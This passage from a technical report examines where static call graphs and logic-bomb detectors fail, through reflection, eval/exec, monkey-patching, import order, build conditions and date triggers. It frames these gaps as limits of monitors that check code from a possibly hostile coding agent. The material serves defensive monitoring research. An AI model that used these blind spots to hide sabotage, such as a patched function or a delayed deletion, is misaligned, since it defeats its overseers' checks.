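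Analyzing joined strings can take a lot of computation because the possibilities multiply. If a name has two parts with ten possible values each, the analysis has to consider 100 names. If a loop adds a letter on each round, the set of possible names may have no limit. The analysis then has to simplify, for instance by recording only that a name ends in `_reports`. In the exporter, that would still be enough for the tool to draw the correct edge without knowing the value of `action`, because `delete_reports` is the only function with that ending.

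String analysis of the source can't resolve the call target in the last row, because the string isn't in the source. An analyst who has `report.json` can give its contents to the tool, but the resulting graph holds only for that version of the file. Someone can later change the call graph by editing one word in the settings, without touching the code.

An analyst can also supply the missing names by hand, but only if the tool reports which calls it could not resolve. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* criticises earlier reflection analyses for failing to do so. Supplying the names also takes time, and if a possibly hostile agent wrote the code, someone else has to do it.

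### Linking to every function that fits

If the name remains unknown, the tool can draw an edge to every function the call might reach. This avoids missing the real edge but adds false ones. The exporter with the `getattr` lookup is small enough that its false edges can be counted.

If `report.json` always names `delete_reports`, the program makes four calls between its own functions: the three in the original graph and one from `export_report` to `delete_reports`. The reflective call passes one argument, and only `load_config` and `delete_reports` take exactly one, so a tool that matches on argument count would add edges to those two. A tool that links the call to every function would also add edges to `main` and to `export_report` itself, but not to `write_file`, since that edge is already in the graph.

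| Rule for the unresolved call | Edges in the graph | False edges | Graph precision | Graph recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw nothing | 3 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Link to functions that take one argument | 5 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Link to every function | 7 | 3 | 57% | 100% |

Filtering by argument count removes two of the three false edges. The remaining one, to `load_config`, is false only under the assumption about the settings. If anyone can edit `report.json`, the edge is real, because some execution could call `load_config` this way.

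In a larger program, the tool can link a reflective call to more wrong functions. Suppose a hypothetical program has 2,000 functions and 10,000 calls that the tool resolves correctly, and 20 of the functions also make one reflective call each, with one real target. If the tool skips the reflective calls, its recall is 99.8%. If it links each of them to every function, it adds nearly 40,000 false edges and precision drops to about 20%. If it links them only to functions with a fitting number of arguments, and one function in ten qualifies, it adds nearly 4,000 false edges and precision is about 72%. Both rules raise recall by 0.2 percentage points.

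These averages can understate the effect on a monitor. If `export_report` can reach just one of the 20 functions that contain a reflective call, the rule that links every such call to every function makes all 2,000 functions in the graph reachable from `export_report`, including `delete_reports`.

Argument counts also do little to narrow the possible call targets in Python. A function can have optional parameters or accept any number of arguments, and a call can unpack a list whose length the tool can't determine. Java method signatures include parameter types, which usually leave fewer candidates.

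Matching by name helps in the plugin example, where the module is unknown but the code contains the name `run`. A tool could link the call to every function called `run` in the project. If a folder contains 30 plugins that each define `run` and the settings load three of them, 27 of the 30 edges are false. That may be acceptable for monitoring, because the false edges lead only to other plugins and the code they can reach.

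PyCG doesn't match ordinary attributes by name. If two classes each have a method `func`, it keeps the methods separate, whereas some JavaScript tools treat all attributes with the same name as one. Salis and colleagues cite one such tool with at least 66% precision and 85% recall, compared with 99.2% precision and 69.9% recall for PyCG. These figures fit the expected trade-off between precision and recall, but they come from different languages and programs, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to name matching.

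Measurements on Java show more clearly how much loose rules inflate a graph. The simplest common algorithm, class-hierarchy analysis, uses only an object's declared type and links a method call to every version of the method in that type and its subclasses. Helm and colleagues found that OPAL, analyzing the application jasml together with the Java library, marked 131,680 methods as reachable with this algorithm and 9,178 with one that tracks which objects a variable can hold.

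Both algorithms passed the same 97 of 123 tests for language features. The 120,000 extra methods didn't help on these tests, because OPAL handles reflection in separate modules that both algorithms share. The extra edges came from ordinary method calls, which the more precise algorithm already resolved. Over-linking is more useful when a tool applies it only to calls it can't otherwise resolve.

### Models for known mechanisms

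Some hidden calls follow a fixed rule that a tool can include. When a Java program calls `Thread.start`, the Java virtual machine (the software that runs compiled Java code) always calls `Thread.run`. No line of the program contains the second call, but a tool can model it by adding an edge wherever the program calls `Thread.start`. GMLLM similarly adds a special edge to model code that runs when a user installs a package. A model of a test framework would link the framework to every function whose name begins with `test`.

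Java's `invokedynamic` instruction needs a much more elaborate model. An ordinary call instruction in compiled Java names a method, but `invokedynamic` names a bootstrap method, which the virtual machine runs to find out what to call. The bootstrap method returns a call site, an object that contains a method handle (a typed pointer to a method). The program can later replace the handle so that the same instruction calls something else.

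Few programmers write such code by hand, but the Java compiler produces it for lambdas, the short functions that Java has allowed inside other code since version 8:

```java
Consumer<String> job = folder -> deleteReports(folder);
job.accept("out");
```

The compiler moves the body of the lambda into a hidden method and puts an `invokedynamic` instruction where the program creates `job`. At run time, the bootstrap method for lambdas generates a new class whose `accept` method calls the hidden one. A conventional tool can find the call to the bootstrap method but not the class that method generates, so it finds no target for `job.accept` and no path to `deleteReports`. Fourtounis and Smaragdakis (2019), in *Deep Static Modeling of invokedynamic*, point out that even a "hello world" program triggers several `invokedynamic` instructions. A tool without support for lambdas may therefore find less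 in a program under Java 8 than in the same program under Java 7.

Their solution does not analyse the code that generates the class. It has rules for what that code achieves. When the analysis meets the creation of a lambda, it invents an object that stands for the result and records which hidden method belongs to it. It then follows the object through the program like any other value. If `job` may hold the object, the call to `accept` gets an edge to the hidden method. Method handles follow a similar rule:

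v may hold a handle for method m, and instruction i invokes v ⇒ add the edge i → m

Each new edge lets more values flow into the parameters of the called method m, and those values may lead to further handles, so the rules must run together with the analysis that tracks values. Fourtounis and Smaragdakis report that their model found all the code that these gaps had made unreachable, in their own test programs and in a suite from other researchers.

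When a program looks up a method handle itself, the model's rule still needs the class, the text of the method's name, and the types of its parameters and result. If the name comes from a settings file, the rule can't identify the method. Lambdas avoid this problem because the compiler stores a direct reference to the lambda's hidden method, so the tool also doesn't have to run a computationally heavy analysis of reflection.

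Dynamic proxies are another case for a model. A Java program can ask for an object that implements a chosen interface without any class in the source that does so. Java generates the class at run time, and it forwards every call to a single method, `invoke`, on a handler that the program supplies. A tool could model this with an edge from each call on the proxy to the handler's `invoke`, but in the tests by Helm and colleagues no tool did so successfully. The scores below are for one algorithm per tool, each of which tracks the objects a variable can hold:

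| Feature | Tests | WALA | Soot | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 16 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Method handles | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| `invokedynamic` | 16 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Dynamic proxies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class loading | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three tools failed every test of class loading, the nearest Java equivalent of Python's dynamic imports. Their `invokedynamic` scores are also some way short of complete, five years after Fourtounis and Smaragdakis published their model, which they built into a different framework, Doop. A monitor benefits from a published technique only if someone has added it to the tool the monitor uses.

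Helm and colleagues found that WALA and Soot tie their support for some language features to particular call-graph algorithms, so developers have to write the same support several times. Soot passed two reflection tests with each of its simpler algorithms and none with its most precise one. OPAL's newer design lets all its algorithms share one set of models.

Progress also depends on what maintainers consider worth fixing. After Rafieian and colleagues used their tool CGRizz to find and report missing call-graph edges, Soot's maintainers added support for dynamic proxies and scheduled support for reflective calls with non-constant arguments for a commercial version. WALA's maintainers confirmed that their tool misses edges for dynamic proxies.

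Compiling Python to Java bytecode to reuse these more mature tools does not solve the problem either. Lai, Luo and colleagues (2015) found in *Evaluating Call Graph Construction for JVM-hosted Language Implementations* that graphs for Python, Ruby, Clojure and Groovy programs were unsound because the compiled code used reflection, `invokedynamic` and code generated at run time. Salis and colleagues cite a study of the same approach for Python in which, in some cases, more than 96% of the results were false.

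A missing model can also cause a gap that looks like the result of reflection. In one program, WALA missed a call on a list inside a plugin object that the program had created by reflection. CGRizz first attributed the missed call to reflection, but its checks rejected that explanation. The program had stored the plugin's data in a map and later retrieved it, and WALA's algorithm lost track of the data because it had no model of maps. Better string analysis would not have recovered the missing edge.

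Models are most useful for mechanisms that many programs share, because one model then repairs many graphs. The exporter's lookup is specific to one program, which reads a function name from the `handler` entry in `report.json` and calls that function. An analyst could write a model for this lookup in a few minutes, but only after noticing it.

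## Code created or replaced at run time by eval and monkey-patching

A computed name can only select a function that the program already contains. Python's `eval` and `exec` can also create functions, because they take a piece of text and run it as code. `eval` accepts a single expression and returns its value, while `exec` accepts any number of statements and returns nothing. Suppose the original `export_report` ends with three more lines:

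```python
    step = "def tidy(folder):\n    delete_reports(folder)\n"
    exec(step, globals())
    tidy(config["out"])
```

The text in `step` defines a function, `tidy`, that calls `delete_reports`. The second argument makes `exec` store `tidy` among the exporter's top-level names, so the last line can call it.

### Why the graph lacks nodes as well as edges

A parser treats the text in `step` like the string `"north,14"`, as a single leaf of the syntax tree, and doesn't look for function definitions inside it. The other graphs build on that tree, so the call graph has no node for `tidy`. A run makes five calls between the exporter's own functions and the graph contains three of them, so graph recall is 60%. The control-flow graph shows the `exec` line as one step, even if the text contains loops and tests. The data-flow graph is missing the path from `config["out"]` to `delete_reports`.

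When a JavaScript program creates a function from text, the static call graph may have no node for that function. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) had to allow for this in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, where they built a tool that traces each missing call edge to its cause.

A tool can handle a call to an unknown name by linking it to every function in the graph, but this doesn't work for unknown text, because the function that runs may not be in the graph. In *What We Eval in the Shadows*, Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues (2021) explain that a sound tool for R, the statistics language they studied, would have to assume the text could redefine every function within its reach, so that even `+` might open a network connection. After a single `eval`, the tool could no longer rely on anything it had worked out about what the names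 in the program mean.

Soundy tools go to the other extreme and assume the text passed to `eval` does nothing, which Goel and colleagues call "unduly optimistic". *JSAI* (2014), a paper about a JavaScript analyser of that name, lists other options. A tool can refuse programs that use `eval`, rewrite them without it, or assume the text behaves in a certain way and enforce this while the program runs. The JSAI analyser uses a mild form of refusal, warning the user whenever the program could call `eval`. None of its 28 real-world test programs used `eval`, so the tests don't show how often users would see that warning.

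### What an analyser can recover from the text

In the exporter, `step` has a constant value, so an analyser can parse it as a small program and add the results to the graph. The analyser also has to work out which variables the text can use. Here the argument `globals()` specifies them, but the rules differ between languages. *The Eval that Men Do*, by Richards, Hammer and colleagues, explains that a direct call to `eval` in JavaScript gives the text access to the local variables around the call, while a call through another name for `eval` gives it only the global ones. An R program can choose almost any set of variables, including those of functions further up the chain of calls.

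If the program builds the text for `eval` from known parts, the analyser can parse each possible result. For example, if the text is `"delete_" + kind + "(folder)"` and `kind` is always either `reports` or `drafts`, there are two possible texts, each containing one call. The analyser can also handle an unknown part if it knows the part's type. The text `"resize(" + n + ")"` always calls `resize` if `n` is a number. If `n` can be any text, it may close the bracket and add further statements, so the analyser can't tell how many calls there will be.

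A static analyzer has no code to parse when a program executes text loaded from outside its source. For example, `exec(config["step"])` runs code stored in `report.json`, so a monitor that reads only the source can't see that code either. A language model could easily understand the constant text in `step`, but it can't read a file that isn't in its prompt.

### How often programs use eval

The best-known count of eval use comes from March 2011, when Richards and colleagues used a modified browser to record what popular websites did. They browsed the top 100 sites by hand for one to five minutes each. They also loaded the top 10,000 automatically, once without further input and once with random clicks.

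| | Top 100, used by hand | Top 10,000, loaded only | Top 10,000, random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that used `eval` | 82% | 50% | 52% |
| Calls recorded | 7,078 | 158,994 | 384,286 |
| Texts that fit a simple pattern | 82% | 71% | 67% |

The 82% applies only to the top 100 sites, though Goel and colleagues later cite it as a figure for all 10,000. The 50% may be too high for `eval` itself. Richards and colleagues often use the word "eval" for a whole group of features that run text as code, and elsewhere in their paper they report that 23% of the sites in the load-only test used `eval` itself.

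Most of the strings passed to `eval` were short. In the manual sessions, about two thirds were under 64 bytes, although the longest was 225 kilobytes. Many only read a variable or turned stored data into an object. Only 7% to 8% of calls changed anything global, which supports the view that most honest uses of `eval` do little harm to a graph's accuracy.

Richards and colleagues also tracked where the text passed to each `eval` call came from. In the manual sessions, more than 3,000 texts combined constants from the program and about 600 were plain constants. Together, these make up about half of the calls, and an analyser could in principle recover their texts. But "constant" here includes constants in scripts that arrived while the page was running. Google's site, for example, fetched a script that contained data as a string and then passed the string to `eval`. An analyser that had only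 the original page would not have found that string.

### How much of it ordinary code could replace

In the manual sessions, 76% of the strings passed to `eval` belonged to categories that Richards and colleagues considered mostly replaceable. One of their examples selects a message by appending a word from the user to `Resource.message_` and passing the result to `eval`. The program could look up the same entry with `Resource["message_" + input]`. A German news site created ten variables, one for each possible version of the Flash plugin, then used `eval` in a loop to find which one was true. The program already had the version number, so one assignment would have been enough.

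Despite such examples, Richards and colleagues concluded that their data did not support their original hope of replacing `eval` with other features. Some programs need it to generate code. Between 25% and 41% of the texts also used local variables, which a lookup like the one above can't reach without further changes to the program.

*Eval begone!*, a follow-up from the same research group, presents Evalorizer, a tool that helps programmers remove unneeded `eval` calls. It had a success rate of over 97% on logs from the top 100 sites. Logs contain the strings a site has already run, so they are a good guide to an honest program whose behavior stays the same. A hostile program could run harmless strings while being logged and a different one later.

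Removing `eval` also doesn't make the graph complete, because the replacement often looks up a function by a computed name. Chakraborty and colleagues found that such lookups caused 70% of the missing call edges in ten versions of a to-do-list application, while code created from text with JavaScript's `Function` constructor caused 10%. The 10% may be an overestimate, because they attributed a missing edge to evaluated text whenever it was involved, even if a computed lookup inside it also contributed. The replacement still helps the analyst, since a lookup can only reach functions that exist, and those have nodes if the tool has read their source.

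Goel and colleagues repeated the study for R and found calls to `eval` in 22.6% of 15,401 public packages. They ran the packages' tests and examples and recorded 49.3 million calls, about half of them from ggplot2, a plotting package. These runs reached only about half of the places that call `eval`.

The evaluated code in R comes from different places than in JavaScript. At 45% of the locations Goel and colleagues observed, the package captured code that its caller had written as an argument, and often changed it before running it. The code started as a string at only 23.5% of the locations. An analyser for R can therefore often read the code but not determine when it will run or with which variables. About 41% of the locations only ever received one simple kind of expression, such as a variable or an assignment, and the researchers think ordinary functions could replace eval at many of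 these.

There is much less evidence for Python. Goel and colleagues cite a study that found few uses of `eval` in 17 programs. Bart's 2015 lecture slides, *Evaluating the Dynamic Behavior of Python Applications*, summarise Holkner and Harland's 2009 study of 24 programs. After startup, five of the programs called `eval` and four used `exec`.

Another study that Goel and colleagues cite found `eval` in 53% of a set of malicious JavaScript programs, where it disguised or carried out the attack. Richards and colleagues reported a similar figure, 50%, for popular sites. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but a monitor can't treat every `eval` as a sign of sabotage.

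### Replacing a function that already exists

To see how monkey-patching, the replacement of a function at run time, affects the graph, save the original exporter as `exporter.py` without its last line, so that importing the file doesn't start the program. A second file, `dry_run.py`, lets users try the exporter without writing anything:

```python
import exporter

def preview(path, text):
    print("would write", len(text), "characters to", path)

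exporter.write_file = preview
```

A third file, `run.py`, starts the program:

```python
import exporter
import dry_run

exporter.main()
```

Python looks up the name `write_file` every time it executes line 18 of the exporter. After `dry_run.py` runs, that name refers to `preview`, so the exporter prints a message instead of writing a file. A call-graph tool that treats the definition on line 7 as permanent still draws an edge from `export_report` to `write_file` rather than to `preview`.

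The run makes three calls between functions in these files, not counting the one that starts `main`, and only two of them match the graph's three edges. Recall is therefore 67%, and precision is also 67% if the program always starts from `run.py`. The graph still looks complete because it has as many edges as the run has calls, and the tool marked no call as unresolved, having found a target for each.

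The wrong edge can also cause errors in a monitor that uses the graph to choose which code a language model reviews. The monitor would send the model the body of `write_file`, which never runs, instead of `preview`, and nothing in the prompt would indicate the mistake.

Monkey-patching has many legitimate uses. *PyTracer* (2021) describes a tool that looks for numerical errors by replacing functions in a Python module with wrappers, which save the arguments and result of each call. Scientists don't have to change their application's source code to use it, so the wrappers don't appear there. If a wrapper calls the original function, a graph without the wrapper still correctly shows whether the program can reach that function, but it omits anything else the wrapper does.

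A program can patch classes as well as modules. After `Report.save = preview_save`, every `Report` object, including those created earlier, uses the new method unless the object or its subclass has its own `save`. Bart's slides also show a program changing the class of a single object, which then uses the new class's methods.

Monkey-patching can also get past run-time checks. *Pyronia* (2019) describes a system that controls which files and devices the parts of a Python program may use. The system blocked unauthorised file access during imports, but its memory protection could not fully stop monkey-patching from tampering with function arguments.

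### Why import order matters

Suppose a fourth file, `archive.py`, also writes reports:

```python
from exporter import write_file

def save_copy(text):
    write_file("copy.txt", text)
```

The first line copies whatever `exporter.write_file` refers to at that moment into a new name in `archive.py`. Later changes to `exporter.write_file` don't affect the copy. What `save_copy` does therefore depends on the order of two imports in `run.py`:

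| Order in `run.py` | Function that `save_copy` calls |
|---|---|
| `import archive`, then `import dry_run` | the original `write_file` |
| `import dry_run`, then `import archive` | `preview` |

Swapping two import lines that look interchangeable changes the correct call graph of another file. The import order can also be hard to determine from the source. Python normally runs a module's top-level code only the first time a program imports it, so the order depends on which file runs the import first. An import may also sit inside a function or a test, so the order can differ from one run to the next.

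If `exporter.py` still ended with a call to `main()`, `import exporter` would produce a whole report using the original `write_file` before `dry_run.py` could replace that function.

To draw the exact edges, an analysis has to track four things:

- Functions must count as values that a name can lose or gain, even when a `def` introduced the name.
- The analysis must recognise that `exporter.write_file` in one file and `write_file` in another can be the same variable, even if a program imports the module under a different name.
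- It must record which names hold copies and when the program made them.
- It must follow the order in which the top-level code of all the modules runs.

An analysis can save computation by ignoring the order and keeping an edge to both functions. For the exporter without `archive.py`, that gives four edges, with 100% recall and 75% precision. PyCG would in principle do this, since it keeps a name's old targets, but only if it reads `dry_run.py` and matches the two names. If the program computes the name it patches, as in `setattr(exporter, name, preview)` with an unknown `name`, each of the exporter's three internal calls would need a second edge, to `preview`.

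### Decorators, metaclasses and import hooks

A decorator is the mildest form of replacement, because it stands directly above the function it affects:

```python
@logged
def write_file(path, text):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
```

This has the same effect as defining the function and then running `write_file = logged(write_file)`. Usually `logged` returns a wrapper that logs the call and then runs the original function, so the correct path goes from `export_report` to the wrapper and then to the original. A decorator can also return an unrelated function. An analysis that follows return values can handle both cases if it has the source of `logged`. A tool that only links the decorator to the function below it, as GMLLM does, doesn't record which function the name refers to afterwards.

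A metaclass is the class of a class, and Python runs its code whenever the program defines a class that uses it. That code receives the new class's methods and can add, wrap or replace any of them before the class exists. Subclasses inherit the metaclass, so the file that defines `class Report(Base)` may contain an ordinary `save` method and no mention of a metaclass, while `Base`'s metaclass, set in another file, replaces `save`. An analyser has to check every class's parents for a metaclass and then work out what its code does to each method.

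An import hook can change a whole module. When a program imports a module, Python tries a list of finders until one finds the module and supplies a loader, which runs the module's code. A program can put its own finder at the front of the list, and that finder's loader can alter the source before Python compiles it. The testing tool pytest does this to make failed `assert` statements show the values they compared.

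With such a hook, the code that runs differs from the file that the analyser read, so the graph may both contain outdated edges and lack nodes. The hook normally affects only modules that the program imports after adding it.

### Finding both constructs in a review

A reviewer can find calls to `exec` with a text search but may not be able to tell what they run. The search can also miss other ways of running text as code. Richards and colleagues counted eight ways for a web page to do this, including the `Function` constructor, timers that accept text and newly written script tags. In manual browsing sessions, more sites used `eval` than the `Function` constructor, but the constructor was used more often. A search for `eval` alone would have missed most of the code that these pages created.

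A rebinding is easy to interpret once someone notices it, but the line `exporter.write_file = preview` has the same form as `exporter.timeout = 30`, which only stores a number. The rebinding is also in a different file from the code it affects, so a reviewer who reads `exporter.py` line by line will find nothing unusual, and neither will a monitor that receives only that file and its graph.

This difference also makes reports of unresolved calls less useful. A careful tool can flag `exec(config["step"])` because it can't determine the text to be executed, but it won't flag line 18 of the exporter as unresolved if it has resolved `write_file` to only the function on line 7.

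A simple check can find the direct cases by listing every assignment to an attribute of an imported module or a class, and keeping those where the attribute already names a function. This would catch `dry_run.py` without analyzing import order. It would miss a patch whose target the program computes, and would also flag test code and tools like PyTracer.

There seems to be no good study of how often Python programs replace functions, so it is unclear how many false alarms such a check would raise in ordinary code. The closest figures come from Holkner and Harland. According to Bart, 22 of their 24 programs added attributes to objects after startup and 13 called `setattr`. These counts are weak evidence about function replacement because they include attributes that hold ordinary data. They also leave out startup, when modules load and many patches take effect.

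## Branches that depend on the environment

A test on the date or the name of the machine normally removes nothing from a program's graphs. Suppose the original `export_report` ends with two more lines, and line 1 also imports `datetime`:

```python
19      if datetime.date.today() >= datetime.date(2027, 1, 1):
20          delete_reports(config["out"])
```

Every static graph includes line 20 despite the condition on line 19. The control-flow graph has an edge from line 19 to line 20 for "true" and one from line 19 to the end of the function for "false". In the program dependence graph, line 20 is control dependent on line 19. The call graph has an edge from `export_report` to `delete_reports`, because line 20 names its target, so the monitor's search correctly finds that the export can reach the deletion.

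The graph doesn't show when the condition holds, since the edge to line 20 has the same label, "true", as the edge from line 16 to line 17. It also doesn't show whether the deletion is appropriate, since a saboteur could write the same two lines as a company that wants to clear out old exports at the start of a year.

Testing has the opposite weakness. However often a test is run in October 2026, the condition on line 19 is false and the test stops there. A tester can set the clock forward, but only after learning that the date matters. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a navigation app that returns the shortest route until a fixed date and a longer one afterwards. The app uses the phone's location and the network in both cases, so its permissions and data flows look normal, and anyone who tests it before the date gets correct routes.

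A precision estimate based on test runs before 2027 would also count the edge to `delete_reports` as false, giving this correct graph a precision of only 75%.

### Code that the build leaves out

Some conditions do remove code from the graph, because a tool evaluates them before the program runs. A C version of the exporter might contain these lines:

```c
    write_file(path, text);
#ifdef CLEANUP
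    delete_reports(path);
#endif
```

Before the compiler parses a C file, a preprocessor deletes the lines whose condition fails. If a call to `delete_reports` is inside `#ifdef CLEANUP` and the build doesn't define `CLEANUP`, the call never reaches the compiler or an analysis tool that works on the compiler's output. The graph then lacks the statement, the call edge and the test. The test is missing because `#ifdef` is an instruction to the preprocessor and creates no branch in the program. If the build does define `CLEANUP`, the call is in the graph but looks unconditional.

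Python has no preprocessor, but `if __debug__:` has a similar effect on a small scale. Code under it is included by default, but Python drops it during compilation when run with the `-O` option. A tool that reads bytecode, as Chen and Li's does, would not find that code in a file compiled this way.

Whole files can depend on the platform too. The Go compiler includes a file named `cleanup_windows.go` only when it builds for Windows. A Python package can list a dependency that is installed only on Windows, so an analyst who installs the package on Linux never downloads it. In both cases, the graph lacks nodes as well as edges.

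Analysis tools can also evaluate an ordinary `if` in advance. The Python type checker mypy checks a program for the platform mypy is running on, unless the user specifies another. On Linux, it skips the code under `if sys.platform == "win32":`, although that code is still in the program.

Graphing every possible build is rarely practical. Ten independent on/off options give 1,024 different programs, and twenty give more than a million. An analyst therefore usually has a graph of only one build, and a finding that no path leads to `delete_reports` holds only for that build.

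### How detectors look for hidden triggers

A logic bomb is harmful code that runs only under particular circumstances. The best-documented detectors look for them in Android apps, and most of their work falls into four steps:

1. Find the conditions in the program.
2. Trace which inputs feed each condition, such as the clock, the location or an incoming message.
3. Check whether the condition guards a sensitive action, such as deleting a file or sending data.
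4. Rank the remaining conditions by how unusual they are, or filter out the ordinary ones.

A simple checker can skip the last two. GrammaTech, a vendor of static analysis tools, describes a rule for C that warns whenever a program compares the current time with a fixed value, but not when it compares two clock readings. In the exporter, a rule like this would flag line 19 whether line 20 deleted the reports or printed a New Year greeting.

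#### TriggerScope

TriggerScope, the tool of Fratantonio and colleagues, also looks at the guarded code. It uses symbolic execution, which goes through the program with symbols in place of unknown values. For each date, location or text message, it records where the value came from and what the program compares it with. A condition p is a trigger if

suspicious(p) and, for some piece of code F, sensitive(F) and controls(p, F)

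A condition is suspicious if it holds only in narrow circumstances, such as after a hard-coded date. The condition can control F directly, as line 19 controls line 20, or through a second test. For example, if a date check sets a variable `expired` and a later `if expired:` guards the deletion, the date check still counts as the trigger.

To find out which conditions control a statement, the tool collects the conditions along every path to it and simplifies the result. In the exporter, one path reaches line 18 with a title and another reaches it without:

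title or (not title) = always true

Line 18 therefore doesn't depend on the title. Without this simplification, the tool would treat the test on line 16 as a guard for everything after it.

Fratantonio and colleagues ran TriggerScope on apps from the Google Play store that use the clock, the location or text messages. Each step removed many of the candidates:

| Input | Apps analysed | With a test on the input | With a suspicious test | Test guards a sensitive action | Left after final filters |
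|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4,950 | 1,026 | 302 | 30 | 10 |
| Location | 3,430 | 137 | 71 | 23 | 8 |
| Text messages | 1,138 | 223 | 89 | 64 | 17 |

Some apps appear in more than one row. In total, the tool flagged 35 of 9,313 supposedly harmless apps, a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. Two of the 35 contained something like a backdoor, but the researchers still counted them as false alarms. The tool detected all 14 malicious apps in the test, although a contractor had written 11 of them for a research programme.

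#### The replication

These results did not replicate well. TriggerScope was not public, so Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. They ran it on 508,122 apps and could analyse about 80% of them. TSOpen flagged 99,651 apps, and 98% of the triggers it reported were time-related checks.

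Samhi and Bartel put the false-alarm rate between 17.2% and 24.6%. The lower figure comes from treating an app as malicious if at least one antivirus engine flagged it, and the higher one from requiring more than 50 engines. In both cases, a malicious app that the detector flags counts as a correct detection even if it is malicious for a reason unrelated to the trigger, so the real rate may be higher.

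They then tried to get closer to the original figure on 11,338 apps chosen in the same way as those in the TriggerScope study:

| Version of TSOpen | Apps flagged | Share of the 11,338 | What the change leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour time limit | 2,373 | 20.9% | – |
| Ignores tests on values it could not determine | 381 | 3.4% | any trigger that depends on such a value |
| Reads only code in the app's own package | 31 | 0.3% | over 93% of the code in some apps |

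Shortening the list of sensitive actions also made the tool miss more malicious apps. The list contained 12,755 Android methods, and Samhi and Bartel had to remove more than 90% of them at random to bring false alarms down to about 0.38%. With the shortened list, the tool missed between 70% and 95% of a set of malicious apps. Shortening the list accounts for only part of that, because the full list already missed 45.7%, and some of the missed apps may not contain a logic bomb.

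The list of "sensitive" methods was part of the problem, because the method that appeared most often in the reported triggers only sets text on the screen. Yet with a different list of 130 methods that can leak data, the analysis still flagged 956 apps. The TriggerScope team read the replication and saw no significant problem with it, so the original 0.38% may depend on details that the TriggerScope paper doesn't give, which makes it an unsafe figure to plan a monitor around.

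TSOpen was more useful to someone already examining an app. Samhi and Bartel checked 200 apps by hand and could locate malicious code from TSOpen's reports in less than two minutes on average.

#### Difuzer

*Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed definition of a suspicious test with a statistical one. The tool starts from 1,285 Android methods that read information about the device or its surroundings. It tracks those values through the program with taint analysis, which marks a value at its source and passes the mark to everything the program computes from it.

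The taint tracker they used can report a marked value only when it reaches a function call, and an `if` is not a call. Difuzer therefore inserts a dummy call before each test and passes it the variables that the test uses. In Python, the result for the exporter would look like this:

```python
    today = datetime.date.today()
    dummy(today)
    if today >= datetime.date(2027, 1, 1):
        delete_reports(config["out"])
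```

If the mark on `today` reaches `dummy`, the test depends on the date.

Difuzer then measures nine properties of each such test and the code it guards. They include the number of sensitive calls, whether the guarded code uses the value from the test, and how many functions the program calls nowhere else. One property compares the two branches. If A is the set of sensitive functions that the program can call in the true branch and B is the set for the false branch, the difference is

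1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For line 19, A contains `delete_reports` and B is empty, so the difference is 1, the maximum. If the false branch called `delete_reports` on a different folder, the difference would be 0.

Difuzer then uses a model trained on 10,000 tests from harmless apps to pick out tests that differ from the usual pattern. In 10,000 malicious apps, this reduced the average number of candidate tests in the developers' own code from 14.6 to 0.24 per app. Difuzer found at least one unusual test in 259 of the apps.

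The researchers checked 102 of these apps by hand and judged that all but one contained a suspicious hidden operation, hence the 99.02% precision in their abstract. But only 30 of the 102 contained a logic bomb, so a monitor that treated every report as sabotage would have been wrong for 71% of them, even though antivirus engines had already flagged all of them as malware. On the same apps, a reimplementation of TriggerScope found two of the 30 logic bombs and raised 35 false alarms.

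Difuzer also flagged 3.54% of the harmless apps, which is no lower than its rate for malicious ones. An analyst can use a Difuzer report to find a place in the code to examine, but the report is very weak evidence of whether the app as a whole is malicious.

Researchers can't easily measure how many logic bombs these tools miss, because no large collection of apps has every logic bomb marked. *TriggerZoo* (2022), a paper on a dataset of apps with artificially inserted logic bombs, notes that finding a logic bomb requires extensive manual inspection even when the app is known malware.

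The detectors also depend on the underlying graphs. Difuzer inherits its taint tracker's incomplete handling of reflection and dynamic loading. If a tool can't resolve the call on line 20, it can find the date test but not the action that the test guards. Difuzer partly compensates by counting reflection in the guarded code as one of its nine properties, so an unresolved call can make a test look more unusual.

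#### Separating flows by condition

A project at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute leaves the judgement to the analyst. Klieber (2023) explains in *Detection of Malicious Code* that ordinary taint analysis merges all flows between the same source and the same sink (a place where data can leave or do damage). If a program uploads a file both when the user asks for it and when a special network message arrives, the analysis reports one flow from files to the network, and the expected flow masks the one triggered by the message.

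The tool avoids this by listing each combination of source, sink and conditional edge, meaning one exit of a test in the control-flow graph. It reads C and C++, but its format would give three entries for the exporter with the date test:

| Source | Sink | Conditional edge |
|---|---|---|
| settings file | write a file | none |
| settings file | write a file | 16→17 |
| settings file | delete reports | 19→20 |

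The first entry is the output path, which the program always uses, and the second is the title. The third leads the analyst directly to the date test. The maximum length of such a list is

sources × sinks × (conditional edges + 1)

The exporter has one source, two sinks and two tests with two exits each, so the limit is 1 × 2 × 5 = 10. The list could become very long in a large program, and Klieber planned filters that would let analysts dismiss tests they had already judged harmless.

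The tool analyses the compiler's intermediate code, and a user who starts from source code must supply a build command. Its list therefore covers only one build and omits any code the preprocessor removed.

Klieber's slides include no measured false-alarm rate, but they record that one group of users asked for a tool that would reduce 100,000 lines of code to 400 for review. These users said the tool would be useful even if 90% of the remaining alerts were false. That standard is realistic for people who examine a few important programs, but not for a monitor that has to accept or reject thousands of changes automatically.

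*Techniques for detection of information flows indicative of inserted malicious code* (Klieber, 2024) describes the project's target as malicious code implanted in otherwise legitimate software. Such code is also closer to sabotage by a coding agent than most Android malware is.

### Honest conditions with the same graph

Each of these tests could replace the one on line 19, and each has an ordinary purpose:

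| Test | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|
| `datetime.date.today() >= datetime.date(2027, 1, 1)` | a retention period or licence ends on that date |
| `os.environ.get("CLEANUP") == "1"` | a feature flag lets the operator switch the clean-up on |
| `platform.system() == "Windows"` | only the Windows version leaves copies that need deleting |

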